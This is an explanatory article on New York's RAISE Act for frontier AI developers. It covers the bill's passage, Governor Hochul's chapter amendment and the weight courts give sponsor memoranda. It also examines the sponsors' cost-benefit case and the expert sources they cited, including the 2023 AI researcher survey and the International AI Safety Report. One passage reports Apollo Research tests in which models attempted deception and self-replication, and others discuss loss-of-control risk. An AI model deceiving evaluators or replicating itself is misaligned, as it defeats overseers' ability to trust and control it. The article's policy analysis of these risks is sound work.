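# New York's RAISE Act: the sponsors' case for it and the amendments agreed with Governor Hochul

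## What is the RAISE Act, and how does a bill become law in New York?

The Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, is a New York State law regulating companies that develop the most powerful artificial intelligence models. The largest of these companies must write, publish and follow a plan for managing the risk that a model contributes to a disaster, meaning the death or serious injury of more than fifty people, or more than a billion dollars in damage. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. The attorney general can sue violators for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Two Democrats sponsored the bill: Assemblymember Alex Bores, who has a master's degree in computer science and worked in the technology industry before his election, and State Senator Andrew Gounardes of Brooklyn. Gounardes announced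 the signing in *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (New York State Senate, 2025), which presented the act as a new minimum standard for AI safety.

The name "RAISE Act" has referred to two rather different texts. Both houses of the legislature passed the first (the passed bill) on 12 June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025, but only after lawmakers had agreed to replace it with a text much closer to a Californian law. That replacement (the amended act) takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law firm Cooley, in *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), judged that the amended act follows California's law closely in many respects but differs in a few important ones.

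### Frontier models, training compute and system cards

The act applies only to "frontier models". The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the bill that produced the amended act, defines a frontier model as a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". A foundation model is one trained on a broad data set, designed for general output, and adaptable to many different tasks. The systems behind ChatGPT and Claude are foundation models.

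An operation here is one piece of arithmetic, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. To train a model, a developer runs data through it and repeatedly adjusts its weights (the billions of numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs) until the outputs improve. Training compute is the total number of operations this takes. The threshold is 10^26 operations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. A good AI chip of the mid-2020s does roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so one chip would need almost 8,000 years to reach the threshold, and 25,000 working together would need about four months. Training compute is only a rough proxy for danger, but lawmakers like it because a developer can estimate it before training starts, whereas nobody knows what a model can do until someone tests it.

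The count includes the first training run as well as later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and other material changes that a developer makes to an earlier foundation model. The passed bill also set a cost threshold of $100 million, which the amended act leaves out.

A system card is the report that a developer publishes alongside a new model, describing the tests it ran, the abilities it found and the risks it sees. Developers were publishing system cards before any state required it. Under the amended act, a developer that must publish a "transparency report" on a new model can do so by including the required information in the model's system card.

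### The two Californian bills

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill would have required developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, at a cost of more than $100 million, to write safety protocols, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost without considering whether they were used in risky settings.

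Newsom then signed a lighter law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), on 29 September 2025. It relies mainly on disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework and reports on new models, and tell the state about serious incidents. The lawyers Berman and Oberfield (2025) point out in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* that California allows up to 15 days for an incident report, and that efforts to bring the same period to New York failed.

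### From the sponsor memorandum to the vote

New York's legislature has two houses, the Assembly and the Senate, and both must pass the same text. A bill therefore usually has a sponsor in each house, and the two sponsors file identical versions under separate numbers. Bores's bill was A6453 and Gounardes's was S6953.

Every Assembly bill comes with a sponsor memorandum. The New York State Assembly's *Rules of the Assembly* use the name "introducer's memorandum" and list what must be in it:

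- the purpose of the bill and a summary of its provisions;
- its fiscal impact on the state and on local governments;
- its impact on the regulation of businesses and individuals;
- whether it creates or changes any fine, prison term or other penalty.

Nothing on that list requires the sponsor to argue for the bill. In practice, however, sponsors use the usual headings (purpose, summary of provisions, justification, prior legislative history, fiscal implications, effective date) and make their case under "Justification". That is the only section that reads like advocacy, and the sponsors of the RAISE Act use it to describe the dangers they had in mind.

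After a bill is introduced, the Speaker refers it to a standing committee. The sponsor can amend it along the way, and each amended version, known as a print, gets a new letter, so A6453 became A6453-A and then A6453-B. With each amendment, the sponsor must file a new memorandum that explains the bill and describes how it differs from the original. Anyone studying the bill later should therefore be able to find an explanation for each change in the text.

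Each bill then needs three readings on three different days, although the rules allow several exceptions. A reading is a stage on the calendar, and nobody has to read the bill aloud. A bill that has spent one legislative day on the list for second reading normally moves to third reading automatically. The state constitution also requires members to have the final text on their desks for three legislative days before they vote, unless the governor waives the wait with a "message of necessity."

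The RAISE Act spent three months in committee and then went through the remaining steps quickly. According to Open States' *A 6453*, a copy of the legislature's log of actions, the Assembly bill moved from the Science and Technology Committee to the Codes Committee on 29 May, to Ways and Means on 11 June, and to the Rules Committee on 12 June. Open States' *S 6953*, which copies the Senate's log, dates nearly all the other steps to 12 June as well. The Senate took its bill out of the Internet and Technology Committee, passed it and sent it to the Assembly, which substituted it for Bores's identical bill and passed it. Such substitutions are routine, and this one is why the law has the Senate bill's number even though Bores introduced his version three weeks before Gounardes.

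### Delivery, approval and the chapter amendment

After passing a bill, the New York legislature must deliver it to the governor, which can take months. Once the bill arrives, the governor has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it, as long as the legislature is in session. Because the clock starts at delivery, the months before it are the natural time for bargaining. The legislature delivered the RAISE Act 180 days after passing it. Berman and Oberfield describe "vigorous negotiations" in this period, in which technology companies pressed hard for a milder law.

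A governor who signs a bill may attach an approval memorandum, a short written statement of reasons. BillTrack50's *NY S06953* lists Hochul's memorandum for the RAISE Act as number 76 of the year. In it she summarised her agreement with the legislature and then wrote, "On the basis of this agreement, I am pleased to sign this bill," as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

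The agreement was for a chapter amendment. Each bill the governor signs becomes a numbered chapter of that year's laws, and a chapter amendment is a second bill that changes that chapter. A New York governor can sign or veto an ordinary bill but cannot edit it, so a governor who wants different wording agrees to sign if lawmakers promise to change the text in the new year. Berman and Oberfield write that Hochul has used this method actively. The promise is political, so members still have to introduce the second bill and vote for it. Until they do, the version the governor wanted changed remains the law.

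The second bill, a chapter amendment, repealed the whole article that the passed bill had added to the state's General Business Law and put a new article under the same number and title. It also moved the start date to 2027. The passed bill was to take effect ninety days after signature, which the law firm Alston & Bird calculated as 19 March 2026, and Hochul signed the chapter amendment on 27 March. On those dates, the passed bill, with its stricter duties and its penalties of up to $30 million, was nominally in force for eight days.

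The full sequence, with the dates for the second bill from BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026), runs as follows.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 5 March 2025 | Bores introduces A6453 in the Assembly |
| 27 March 2025 | Gounardes introduces its twin, S6953, in the Senate |
| 16 May 2025 | Print A appears in the Assembly |
| 3 June 2025 | Print A appears in the Senate |
| 9 June 2025 | Print B appears in both houses |
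| 12 June 2025 | Both houses pass S6953-B |
| 9 December 2025 | The Senate delivers the bill to the governor |
| 19 December 2025 | Hochul signs it, with an approval memorandum |
| 6 January 2026 | Bores introduces the chapter amendment, A9449 |
| 8 January 2026 | Gounardes introduces its twin, S8828 |
| 28 January 2026 | The Senate passes S8828 |
| 11 March 2026 | The Assembly passes S8828 |
| 20 March 2026 | The legislature delivers S8828 to the governor |
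| 27 March 2026 | Hochul signs it as chapter 96 of the laws of 2026 |
| 1 January 2027 | The amended act takes effect |

### What a sponsor memorandum is worth in court

A sponsor memorandum is not law, but it can matter in court. Judges interpreting an unclear statute sometimes ask what the legislature intended, and the memorandum is often among the few surviving statements of a bill's purpose. Congressional committees publish long reports on their bills, but New York's standing committees do not issue written reports when they send a bill on, according to *Legislative Intent in New York State* (Carter 2001). The governor's counsel collects the memorandum, along with letters from agencies, bar associations and lobbyists, in a file called the bill jacket.

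Courts start with the words of the statute. In *Roosevelt Raceway v. Monaghan* (1961), the Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, held that where the language is plain there is "neither need nor warrant to look elsewhere for its meaning". The rule is less firm than it sounds, since lawyers on opposite sides seldom agree on what is plain, and judges also cite memoranda to confirm a reading they have already reached. In *Reddington* (2008), for example, which appears in Legislative Intent Service's *Recent New York Cases*, the Court of Appeals had to decide which hospital employees a whistleblower law protected. It held that "perform health care services" covered people who actually supply care, not those who merely coordinate with them, and then quoted the "Justification" part of the Assembly memorandum as further support.

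The weight a document carries also depends on when it was written. In *Matter of Delmar Box Co.* (1955), one side relied on a memorandum that the bill's sponsor had written to the governor after the legislature voted. Judge Stanley Fuld gave it no weight because nothing showed that the other legislators had known of the sponsor's broad view when they passed the bill. Carter draws the general rule that such material should date from before the legislature considered the bill. An introductory memorandum meets that test, but most other papers in a bill jacket do not. He also raises a possible exception for papers that reached the governor before she decided whether to sign or veto the bill, since that decision is part of lawmaking. The New York State Library's *Legislative Intent* includes the governor's approval message among the sources that researchers should consult.

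Even a memorandum that arrives in time has limited force. An appellate court in *Recreation Lines v. Public Service Commission* described memoranda urging a bill's approval as "merely an aid to construction", and ruled against the party whose argument rested on legislative intent. A memorandum also cannot create a duty that is missing from the statute. If the RAISE sponsors wrote that their bill would prevent some harm, but no section of the bill dealt with it, the memorandum would not require developers to prevent that harm.

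The 2025 memoranda carry even less weight after the chapter amendment, because the sponsors wrote them to explain an article that the legislature has since repealed. A judge reading the amended act would probably start with the findings in its first section, which lawmakers voted on with the rest of the act, and then turn to the memoranda filed with the second bill. The earlier memoranda could still help with phrases that the second bill kept from the first. For wording taken from SB 53, California's legislative record may be the better guide.

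## What did the sponsor memoranda say the bill was for?

In the memorandum he filed with A6453 in March 2025, Alex Bores warned that advanced AI might cause human extinction. His four demands of the companies building it were fairly mild, and a cautious company might meet them anyway. Two articles written around the time of the bill's introduction quote the memorandum: *N.Y. lawmaker set to unveil AI safety bill*, from Pluribus News, which covers state politics, and *The RAISE Act* (2025), from MultiState, which tracks state legislation.

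Bores wrote that AI was "driving groundbreaking scientific advances" and had "potential for unimaginable benefits", but that it also posed "significant risks", including "massive cyber attacks, or even human extinction". He cited a 2023 open letter that called for a pause in developing frontier models. He also cited a survey from the same year in which, according to Pluribus News, between a third and a half of top AI researchers saw a 10% chance that an AI system could go rogue and imperil humanity. Bores conceded that 10% "might seem modest under many circumstances", but called it "an unacceptable level of risk" when extinction was at stake.

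Set out step by step, the sponsors' case runs as follows.

1. AI could bring enormous benefits.
2. It could also cause human extinction, and many leading researchers put the chance at 10%.
3. A 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable.
4. Developers take safety precautions voluntarily, so they can drop them when the precautions become inconvenient.
5. Therefore the law should make developers have a safety plan, have a third party review it, not fire employees who flag risks, and disclose major security incidents.

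Neither article quotes the memorandum on voluntary precautions, but the sponsors addressed them elsewhere. Bores was the most precise, saying in an official statement quoted in Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* that no law required a company to have a safety plan, make it reasonable, or follow it. Gounardes made the same point in a statement on the New York State Senate's website on the day the bill passed, and compared the bill's safeguards to seatbelts and airbags.

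The argument also depends on the unstated assumption that the four duties would make a disaster less likely. Without that assumption, the conclusion doesn't follow, however high the risk is.

Bores acknowledged that the bill was narrow, writing that it "just tries to reduce the chance" that AI "kills us all", whether on purpose or by accident. He thought other harms, such as algorithmic discrimination, belonged in separate bills, and he had some ready. Pluribus News lists his bills on discrimination against consumers, strict liability for harms caused by AI, and watermarks for synthetic content.

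The line about killing us all describes the bill's motive better than its scope. The introduced bill defined critical harm as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come about either through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or through a model acting with little human intervention and doing something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. A cyberattack that caused $1 billion in damage and killed nobody could qualify. The text of the Senate companion bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), has no findings section and doesn't mention extinction.

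### The four duties in the text of the introduced bill

The memorandum summarized each duty in a few words. The version of the bill published by the New York State Assembly described the duties in more detail and was usually stricter.

A large developer had to implement a written safety plan before deploying a frontier model. The plan had to specify reasonable protections against critical harm, describe in detail how the company tested for it, and make named senior staff responsible for compliance. It also had to cover cybersecurity, including against "sophisticated actors", which Bores later said meant foreign states. The developer had to publish the plan with sensitive parts removed, show the attorney general the full version on request, and review it every year. A company had to write a shorter plan before training its first model of this size.

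Bores wrote in the memorandum that a third party should review the safety plan. The bill went further and required an annual independent audit of everything in its transparency section, which covered the company's safeguards and record-keeping as well as its plan. Auditors would see unredacted documents, list any breaches and sign their findings, and the company would have to publish a redacted copy of the report.

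Developers also could not stop employees from taking a concern to management or the attorney general, or retaliate in any way, not just by firing, against those who did. "Employee" included corporate officers, as well as contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on the risk of critical harm. Employees were protected if they had reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities posed an unreasonable or substantial risk of critical harm, even if the company was breaking no law. The penalty for retaliation was at most $10,000 per employee for each violation, payable to the employee, a trivial sum for a company that spends $100 million on computing.

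As for incidents, a developer had 72 hours to tell the attorney general, and no duty to tell the public. The bill listed four kinds:

- a model acting on its own, other than at a user's request;
- theft, leak or misuse of a model's weights;
- a critical failure of technical or administrative controls;
- unauthorised use of a model.

An event on this list counted only if it gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", so a company could decide that a strange event did not meet that standard.

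MultiState noticed that the memorandum's list omitted a fifth duty, which it summarized as "don't deploy unsafe models". The bill barred large developers from deploying any frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This was the only rule that could keep a finished model off the market, so it best fits a warning about extinction. Bores's omission of it from his summary is odd. He may have thought that four familiar-sounding duties would win support more easily than a ban.

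Bores later changed his list. In his Transformer article, *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry’s race to the bottom*, he said developers must publish a safety plan, follow it, disclose critical incidents, and not release models that their own tests find unreasonably dangerous. The list now included the ban on releasing such models. It omitted the audit and the protection for employees because lawmakers had removed both before the vote.

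Under the introduced bill, the attorney general could seek fines for breaches other than retaliation of up to 5% of the total computing cost of training the developer's frontier models, and up to 15% for a repeat violation. A company that had just passed the $100 million threshold would have faced at most about $5 million for a first violation and $15 million for a repeat.

### How Bores said the duties would work

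Bores supplied much of the missing reasoning in an interview with Nathan Labenz for *The RAISE Act*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution recorded before the legislature voted. He said most people in the field were good actors, but nearly all the companies in question were under pressure from quarterly profits. He gave the example of a company that is two months behind in the race to AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can) and decides to "just skip this test". If the company wrote its plan earlier, when it faced no deadline, and the law holds it to that plan, skipping the test has consequences.

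He compared this with cigarette companies that knew their product caused cancer and denied it, and with oil companies that knew for decades about climate change. His point was that a company can keep selling a product after its own research shows a danger. He wasn't saying that AI is like smoking, and he told Labenz that he uses AI every day.

The comparison with tobacco companies suits some of the duties well, because an auditor, a protected employee or a compulsory incident report can reveal what a company would prefer to hide. It helps much less when the company doesn't know, since the tobacco companies' research was correct but a developer's tests may miss what a model can do. Labenz pressed Bores on this, noting that evaluators often admit they cannot tell whether they have found the limits of a model's abilities. Bores said the short answer to how much testing is enough was the "totally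 unsatisfying" reasonable person standard, by which courts ask what a sensible person would have done in the same position. He added that testing methods change every few months, so a statute that spelled them out would soon be obsolete.

He accepted that the bill largely let companies "grade their own homework", with two checks, a third-party audit and a requirement that the plan be reasonable. The second check meant that a company could not comply by publishing a plan to do nothing, and it was the only one of the two left after lawmakers dropped the audit.

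Bores also argued that the duties were light, because the companies had largely made the same commitments during the Biden administration and in many cases were already keeping them. This is a fair answer to the objection that the bill would cost too much, but it also limits what the bill could achieve. If a company already writes plans and runs tests, a law requiring them changes little at first and is mostly useful for preventing the company from stopping later. In Transformer, Bores compared the bill to data security rules, under which New York sets minimum standards and the attorney general has won cases against companies that fell short. He wrote that companies know their own best practices better than regulators do, but that without enforcement they "race to the bottom".

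He gave Labenz a more practical reason for concentrating on extreme risks. He sorts concerns about AI by whether they are optimistic or pessimistic, short-term or long-term, and about a particular use or models in general. Most of his colleagues' bills dealt with harms already happening, such as discrimination and loss of privacy, so he chose to work on long-term dangers, which few legislators were addressing. He acknowledged that AI "probably wouldn't be towards the top" if someone polled his district, but said constituents who learned of his background often told him they were terrified and glad someone was thinking about it.

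### Does a 10% risk of extinction support these duties?

If the risk of extinction is 10%, the four duties look far too weak. Even if they worked well and removed a tenth of the danger, the risk would fall only to 9%, and nobody who finds 10% unacceptable would be content with that. Reducing it to one in a thousand would require removing 99% of the danger, and Bores never suggested that a published plan and a yearly audit could do that. A 10% risk would point towards a licensing system, strict limits on training, or the pause demanded in the letter he cited.

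The ban on unsafe deployment narrowed this gap only a little, because it applied to one developer and one model at a time, while the 10% figure concerned AI as a whole. Each company could argue that its own model added very little to the total.

Bores is better read as arguing for a minimum. He called the duties "the bare minimum that New Yorkers expect", and told Labenz that the bill laid down "a floor". On this reading the argument holds up, because a danger that justifies strong measures normally justifies weak and cheap ones too. But politics explains why he stopped at these four better than the 10% figure does. Bores told Pluribus News that he had taken out the most controversial parts of California's SB 1047, and his bill didn't require developers to be able to shut a model down in an emergency. Government Technology's *N.Y. State Bill Could Revive Dead California AI Bill* likewise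 reported, from an early draft, that he hoped to meet many of the objections that had stopped SB 1047.

A calculation shows how much the 10% matters. Let *p* be the yearly chance of a disaster without the law, *r* the fraction of that chance the duties remove, and *H* the disaster's harm in dollars. The law's expected yearly benefit is *p* × *r* × *H*. On this narrow test, the law is worth having if that benefit exceeds its yearly cost *C*, so *p* must exceed *C* / (*r* × *H*).

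*Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, a critique of the bill from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, provides a starting point for estimating the cost. It reports that leading language models, when asked to read the bill and estimate the work of complying, gave answers ranging from 1,070 to 2,810 hours per company in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in later years. The estimates vary widely, and chatbot estimates are weak evidence, but they give an order of magnitude. At an assumed $200 an hour, the highest figure comes to $562,000 per company, or about $5.6 million for ten companies. Rounding up to $10 million a year leaves some room for outside auditors.

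The table gives the yearly chance of disaster at which the law's benefits would equal its costs. The figures are based on a value of $10 million per human life, somewhat below the figure US regulators tend to use.

| Size of the disaster | If the duties remove 10% of the risk | If they remove 1% of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion, the bill's minimum | 1 in 10 | certainty |
| $100 billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
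| $10 trillion, a very severe pandemic | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Extinction (8 billion deaths) | 1 in 800 million | 1 in 80 million |

The case for the bill is weak for the smallest disasters it covered, unless they are quite likely or the duties work well, but it is strong for a large pandemic even at low odds. The exact probability hardly matters for extinction. A 10% chance spread evenly over a century is about 1 in 1,000 a year, more than ten thousand times the probability required for the argument to hold in either column.

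A reader can reject the 10% figure and still support the bill. In *Consider supporting Alex Bores*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a donor to Bores's congressional campaign puts the odds of extinction at about one in fifty but still backs the act. The case doesn't depend on extinction either. In an Institute for Law & AI commentary, a writer who is sceptical of AI regulation in general supports targeted rules because near-future systems might cause disasters that kill hundreds, thousands or millions of people.

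The same arithmetic would also support far more expensive measures. If extinction has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year, a measure costing $1 trillion a year would pass the test by removing little more than 1% of the risk. A modest disclosure law and a vast restriction on the industry could both pass, so the test is little help in choosing between them. The law also has no benefit, at any level of risk, unless *r* is above zero. If the duties made matters slightly worse, for instance by moving safety researchers from testing to paperwork, the enormous value of *H* would count against the law just as heavily. The case is weakest on how much the law would reduce the danger, and the quoted passages of the memorandum give a figure only for the danger itself.

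Bores also made an argument that doesn't depend on these sums. His memorandum compared the safety plan to the requirements placed on daycare centres. Fisher Phillips' *New York Poised to Enact First-of-Its-Kind AI Safety Law* (2025) quotes a sharper version he gave later: "We don't let someone open a daycare without a safety plan." He argued that the most powerful technology ever built should have one too. This is an appeal to consistency. We expect daycares to plan for fires without first surveying experts, because a plan costs little and the children's safety matters.

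The comparison is rhetorically effective and a reasonable argument for requiring some plan. But New York also requires daycare centres to get official permission to open, meet detailed rules on staffing and premises, and undergo inspections. The introduced bill required neither a licence nor state inspections, so the comparison supports a stricter law than the one Bores proposed. An opponent could reply that regulators have decades of experience with what goes wrong in daycare centres and almost none with frontier models. That inexperience is a good reason to let developers write their own plans, but also a reason to expect less from those plans.

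### The Senate memorandum and the later prints

Pluribus News and MultiState were describing the Assembly memorandum, before Gounardes introduced an identical Senate bill. Because the bills were identical, he had no different duties to justify. Bores then had to file a new memorandum with each of the two later printed versions of the bill.

The law firm Fisher Phillips summarised the Assembly memorandum on 23 June 2025, after the final round. Its summary lists four concerns:

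- tests in which models attempted deception and self-replication, attributed to Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and dated 2024;
- growing risks that AI could help someone design a biological weapon;
- public warnings from OpenAI, Anthropic and others that their models were approaching critical levels of risk;
- admissions from within the industry that federal regulation would not arrive in time.

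The summary mentions neither the survey nor the letter calling for a pause. Bores may have rewritten his justification between March and June, replacing a forecast about extinction with evidence about existing models. Or the law firm and the earlier articles may have picked different passages from much the same document. The date of the Apollo tests doesn't show which happened, since Bores could already have cited them in March.

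The Assembly's rules required Bores to address the bill's cost to the state, but none of the three accounts reports what he wrote about that or about earlier New York bills. The introduced bill gave the attorney general's office new work, including receiving safety plans, audit reports and incident notices, but it set aside no money for this and created no new office. Both March articles name a California bill, SB 1047, as the predecessor.

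The concerns in the June summary make a less dramatic case than a one-in-ten chance of extinction, but probably one that is harder to dismiss. A legislator who distrusted surveys about extinction could still consider how the models had behaved in tests and what their developers had said about them.

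## How good was the expert opinion the sponsors cited?

Bores and Gounardes cited real experts and usually quoted them accurately. But the sponsors' own text around the quotations tended to make the danger sound closer, or the experts more united, than the originals did. The sponsors cited a survey of AI researchers, an international report on AI safety, a Californian report on AI policy, warnings from OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, and the European Union's new rules for AI developers. Most of this is evidence that AI is dangerous. The European rules are evidence for a separate claim, that companies could comply with a law like the RAISE Act.

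### The survey behind the 10% figure

Pluribus News, in its account of Bores's memorandum, described a 2023 survey in which a third to a half of top researchers saw a 10% chance of disaster, but did not name it. The year and result closely match a survey conducted in October 2023 and reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). Between 37.8% and 51.4% of its respondents, depending on the question, saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction.

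Grace works at AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California. Her team tried to contact everyone who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal, and reached 18,459 working email addresses. They offered $50 for taking part, and 2,778 people (15%) replied. "Top AI researchers" is a generous description of this group, because the median respondent had worked in their area of AI for only five years.

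Most respondents answered two questions about disaster. The first asked them to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100% among possible long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. The second, which had three versions assigned at random, asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

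| What the question asked about | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An extremely bad long-run outcome, such as extinction | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from "future AI advances" | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 41–50% |
| The same, from "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| The same as the second row, but "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41–50% |

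For the three extinction questions, Grace and colleagues give the last column only as a range, from 41.2% to 51.4%. The top figure belongs to the question about control, the only one of the three with a median answer of 10%. A median of 10% means that at least half the respondents gave 10% or more.

The paraphrase in Pluribus News described an AI system that "could go rogue", which fits only the question about control. The other questions also cover disasters such as those people cause by using AI as a weapon. So the paraphrase combined the wording of one question with the results of all four. For rogue AI alone, the correct figure was about half, so "a third to a half" understated it. The paraphrase also changed "at least 10%" to "10%", which made the result sound milder. On the other hand, Bores wrote of extinction, whereas the questions also counted permanent disempowerment, in which people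 survive but lose control of their future.

The median answer to the broadest extinction question was 5%, so an opponent could truthfully say that the typical researcher saw half the 10% risk Bores described. The mean was 16.2%, because a minority gave very high numbers. Someone who doesn't know which researchers to trust, and so weights them equally, should use the mean. By that reasoning, Bores could have cited a higher number.

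### How far can the survey be trusted?

Extinction through loss of control is one kind of extinction from AI, so it cannot be more likely than extinction from AI in general. Yet the respondents who were asked the narrower question gave higher probabilities. The 2022 edition of the survey had the same medians, so the pattern is unlikely to be chance. Mentioning loss of control probably raised the estimates by bringing a vivid scenario to mind.

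Grace and colleagues acknowledge that wording has large effects. They asked one group when machines would outperform people at every task, and the combined forecast gave even odds by 2047. Another group, asked about every occupation, gave even odds only by 2116, although the two events are nearly the same. In a 2023 study they cite, by Ezra Karger and others, college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked. Estimates were much lower when people first saw the odds of other rare events. Grace's team reply that training in mathematics might protect AI researchers from such a large effect, and that respondents who had thought more about AI risk gave higher numbers, so further examples of risks probably wouldn't lower their answers drastically. The second argument is only partly convincing, because people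 who already worry about AI may spend more time thinking about its risks.

The low response rate is a more familiar objection. If worried researchers were more likely to reply, the survey would overstate how worried the profession is. Grace's team kept the invitations vague about the subject to prevent this, and when they checked for bias, they found none large enough to change the results much. They also point out that a 15% response rate is respectable for a survey sent to more than 20,000 people. Even if every researcher who ignored the invitation thought the risk was below 10%, about 1,000 published researchers put it at 10% or higher.

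It is harder to judge whether AI researchers are experts on this question. Grace's team concede that researchers who build AI systems have no special training in forecasting. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a smaller survey, found that many highly skilled AI experts had limited exposure to core AI safety concepts. Its author set out to explain why estimates of existential risk range from effectively zero, by the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, to 99%, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Grace's team answer that educated guesses are all anyone has, and that averaging many poor guesses can give a fairly good one.

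These objections are strong enough that nobody should treat the 10% figure as a measurement. But the case for a minimum standard of safety needs only the weaker claim that many people who know the technology take the possibility of extinction seriously, which the objections weaken much less. In the survey, 57.8% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome.

The survey gives less support to the open letter calling for a pause, which Bores cited beside it. When Grace and colleagues asked what pace of progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic, 35% chose slower, 27% the current speed and 38% faster. Respondents also tended to be hopeful about superhuman AI, with 68% thinking good outcomes more likely than bad ones. But 70% thought society should give safety research a higher priority.

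The answers were already 17 months old when Bores introduced his bill, and newer figures are hard to compare with them. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked an audience at Harvard University a slightly changed version of the broadest extinction question. The median answer before the event was in the 40% to 60% range, compared with 5% among the researchers surveyed in 2023. The gap mainly reflects who was sampled, since people who choose to attend a talk on AI risk are likely to be worried already. The audience also chose from ranges, whereas the researchers filled in a number.

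Some people in the AI industry now give estimates as high as the one Bores cited, over a much shorter period. Common Dreams, a news site, reported in September 2026 that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at above 10%. He also said the risk from current models was low. Bores's figure had no time limit, and only one of the four questions in the 2023 survey included one, which was a hundred years.

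### How soon did the international experts expect trouble?

After the legislature voted, the sponsors turned to sources with more official standing. In *Sen. Gounardes & AM Bores* (2025), a press release of 31 July, they cited the International AI Safety Report as warning that "near-future AI systems may result in" several harms: "AI-enabled hacking or biological attacks", society losing control of AI, and large effects on the labour market.

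The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) grew out of a 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park in England. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, chaired the report, and 96 experts contributed. The sponsors' description of it as "led by a panel of expert advisors from 30 countries" is slightly inaccurate. Thirty governments, the EU, the United Nations and the OECD each nominated an adviser, but Bengio led the work, and the experts had full control of the text.

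The list is accurate, but the sponsors added "near-future". The experts wrote that evidence of these risks was "gradually emerging" as AI became more capable. In the next sentence, they said they disagreed about how to interpret that evidence. Some thought "that such risks are decades away", while others expected that AI could cause society-scale harm within a few years. The sponsors left out that disagreement and adopted the second group's view. By writing "may", they kept some doubt about whether the harms would happen, but they expressed no doubt about the timing.

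The omission would have been more obvious if the quotation had come from an earlier edition. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) says in a single sentence that nearly the same list of risks could emerge "although the likelihood of these scenarios is debated among researchers". The January 2025 edition put that qualification in a separate sentence, which made it easier to cut.

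The experts found some of the listed risks better supported than others, as the *International AI Safety Report* shows by assessing each risk separately.

- **Biological attacks.** AI systems could give some guidance on reproducing known weapons. In one set of experiments, a system sometimes wrote better plans for producing them than human experts with internet access did. Carrying out such a plan still took substantial resources and skill.
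- **Hacking.** Systems could handle cybersecurity tasks of low and medium complexity, and state-sponsored hackers were exploring them. The experts couldn't tell whether attackers or defenders would gain more.
- **Loss of control.** The experts broadly agreed that the AI of the time lacked the abilities needed. They disagreed widely about the next several years, with some calling loss of control implausible and others likely.
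- **Jobs.** Many people could lose their current jobs, although many economists expected new ones to offset the losses partly or completely.

The last item was irrelevant to the case for the RAISE Act, which did nothing about unemployment. The first two supported the bill best, because the experts could cite what systems had already done in tests. The memorandum's warning about extinction relied more on loss of control, about which the experts disagreed most.

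The sponsors passed over a passage that would have supported their case better. The experts described an "evidence dilemma", in which lawmakers who act early may adopt measures that prove useless or unnecessary, while those who wait for proof may get it too late. Lawmakers can accept this argument without believing that disaster is near. It favours measures that impose little burden and also produce information, such as a duty to report safety incidents. The experts did not draw that conclusion because recommending policies was outside their remit.

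After January 2025, the evidence shifted towards the sponsors' view of the timing. Bengio had already warned, in a note on results OpenAI released after the report was written, that AI had become more capable since the experts made their assessments. In October 2025, he wrote in the First Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) that new training methods let systems reason step by step and work alone for longer. He added that the same advances created new challenges in biological risk, cyber security and the oversight of AI systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) has a separate section on each of the four risks the sponsors listed, and still groups them under "emerging risks".

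### Was the time to regulate running out?

In the July press release, the sponsors also claimed a "growing consensus among experts" that the window for dealing with severe risks "may close soon". They supported this by quoting what they called "one recent report". *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) said that "the opportunity to establish effective AI governance frameworks may not remain open indefinitely".

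Governor Newsom had requested this work in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047. Three prominent academics led it, including the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. But one report does not establish a consensus, and "may not remain open indefinitely" is a much weaker statement than "may close soon". The sponsors repeated their claim in August, and the New York State Senate's announcement of the signing in December repeated the part about a growing consensus.

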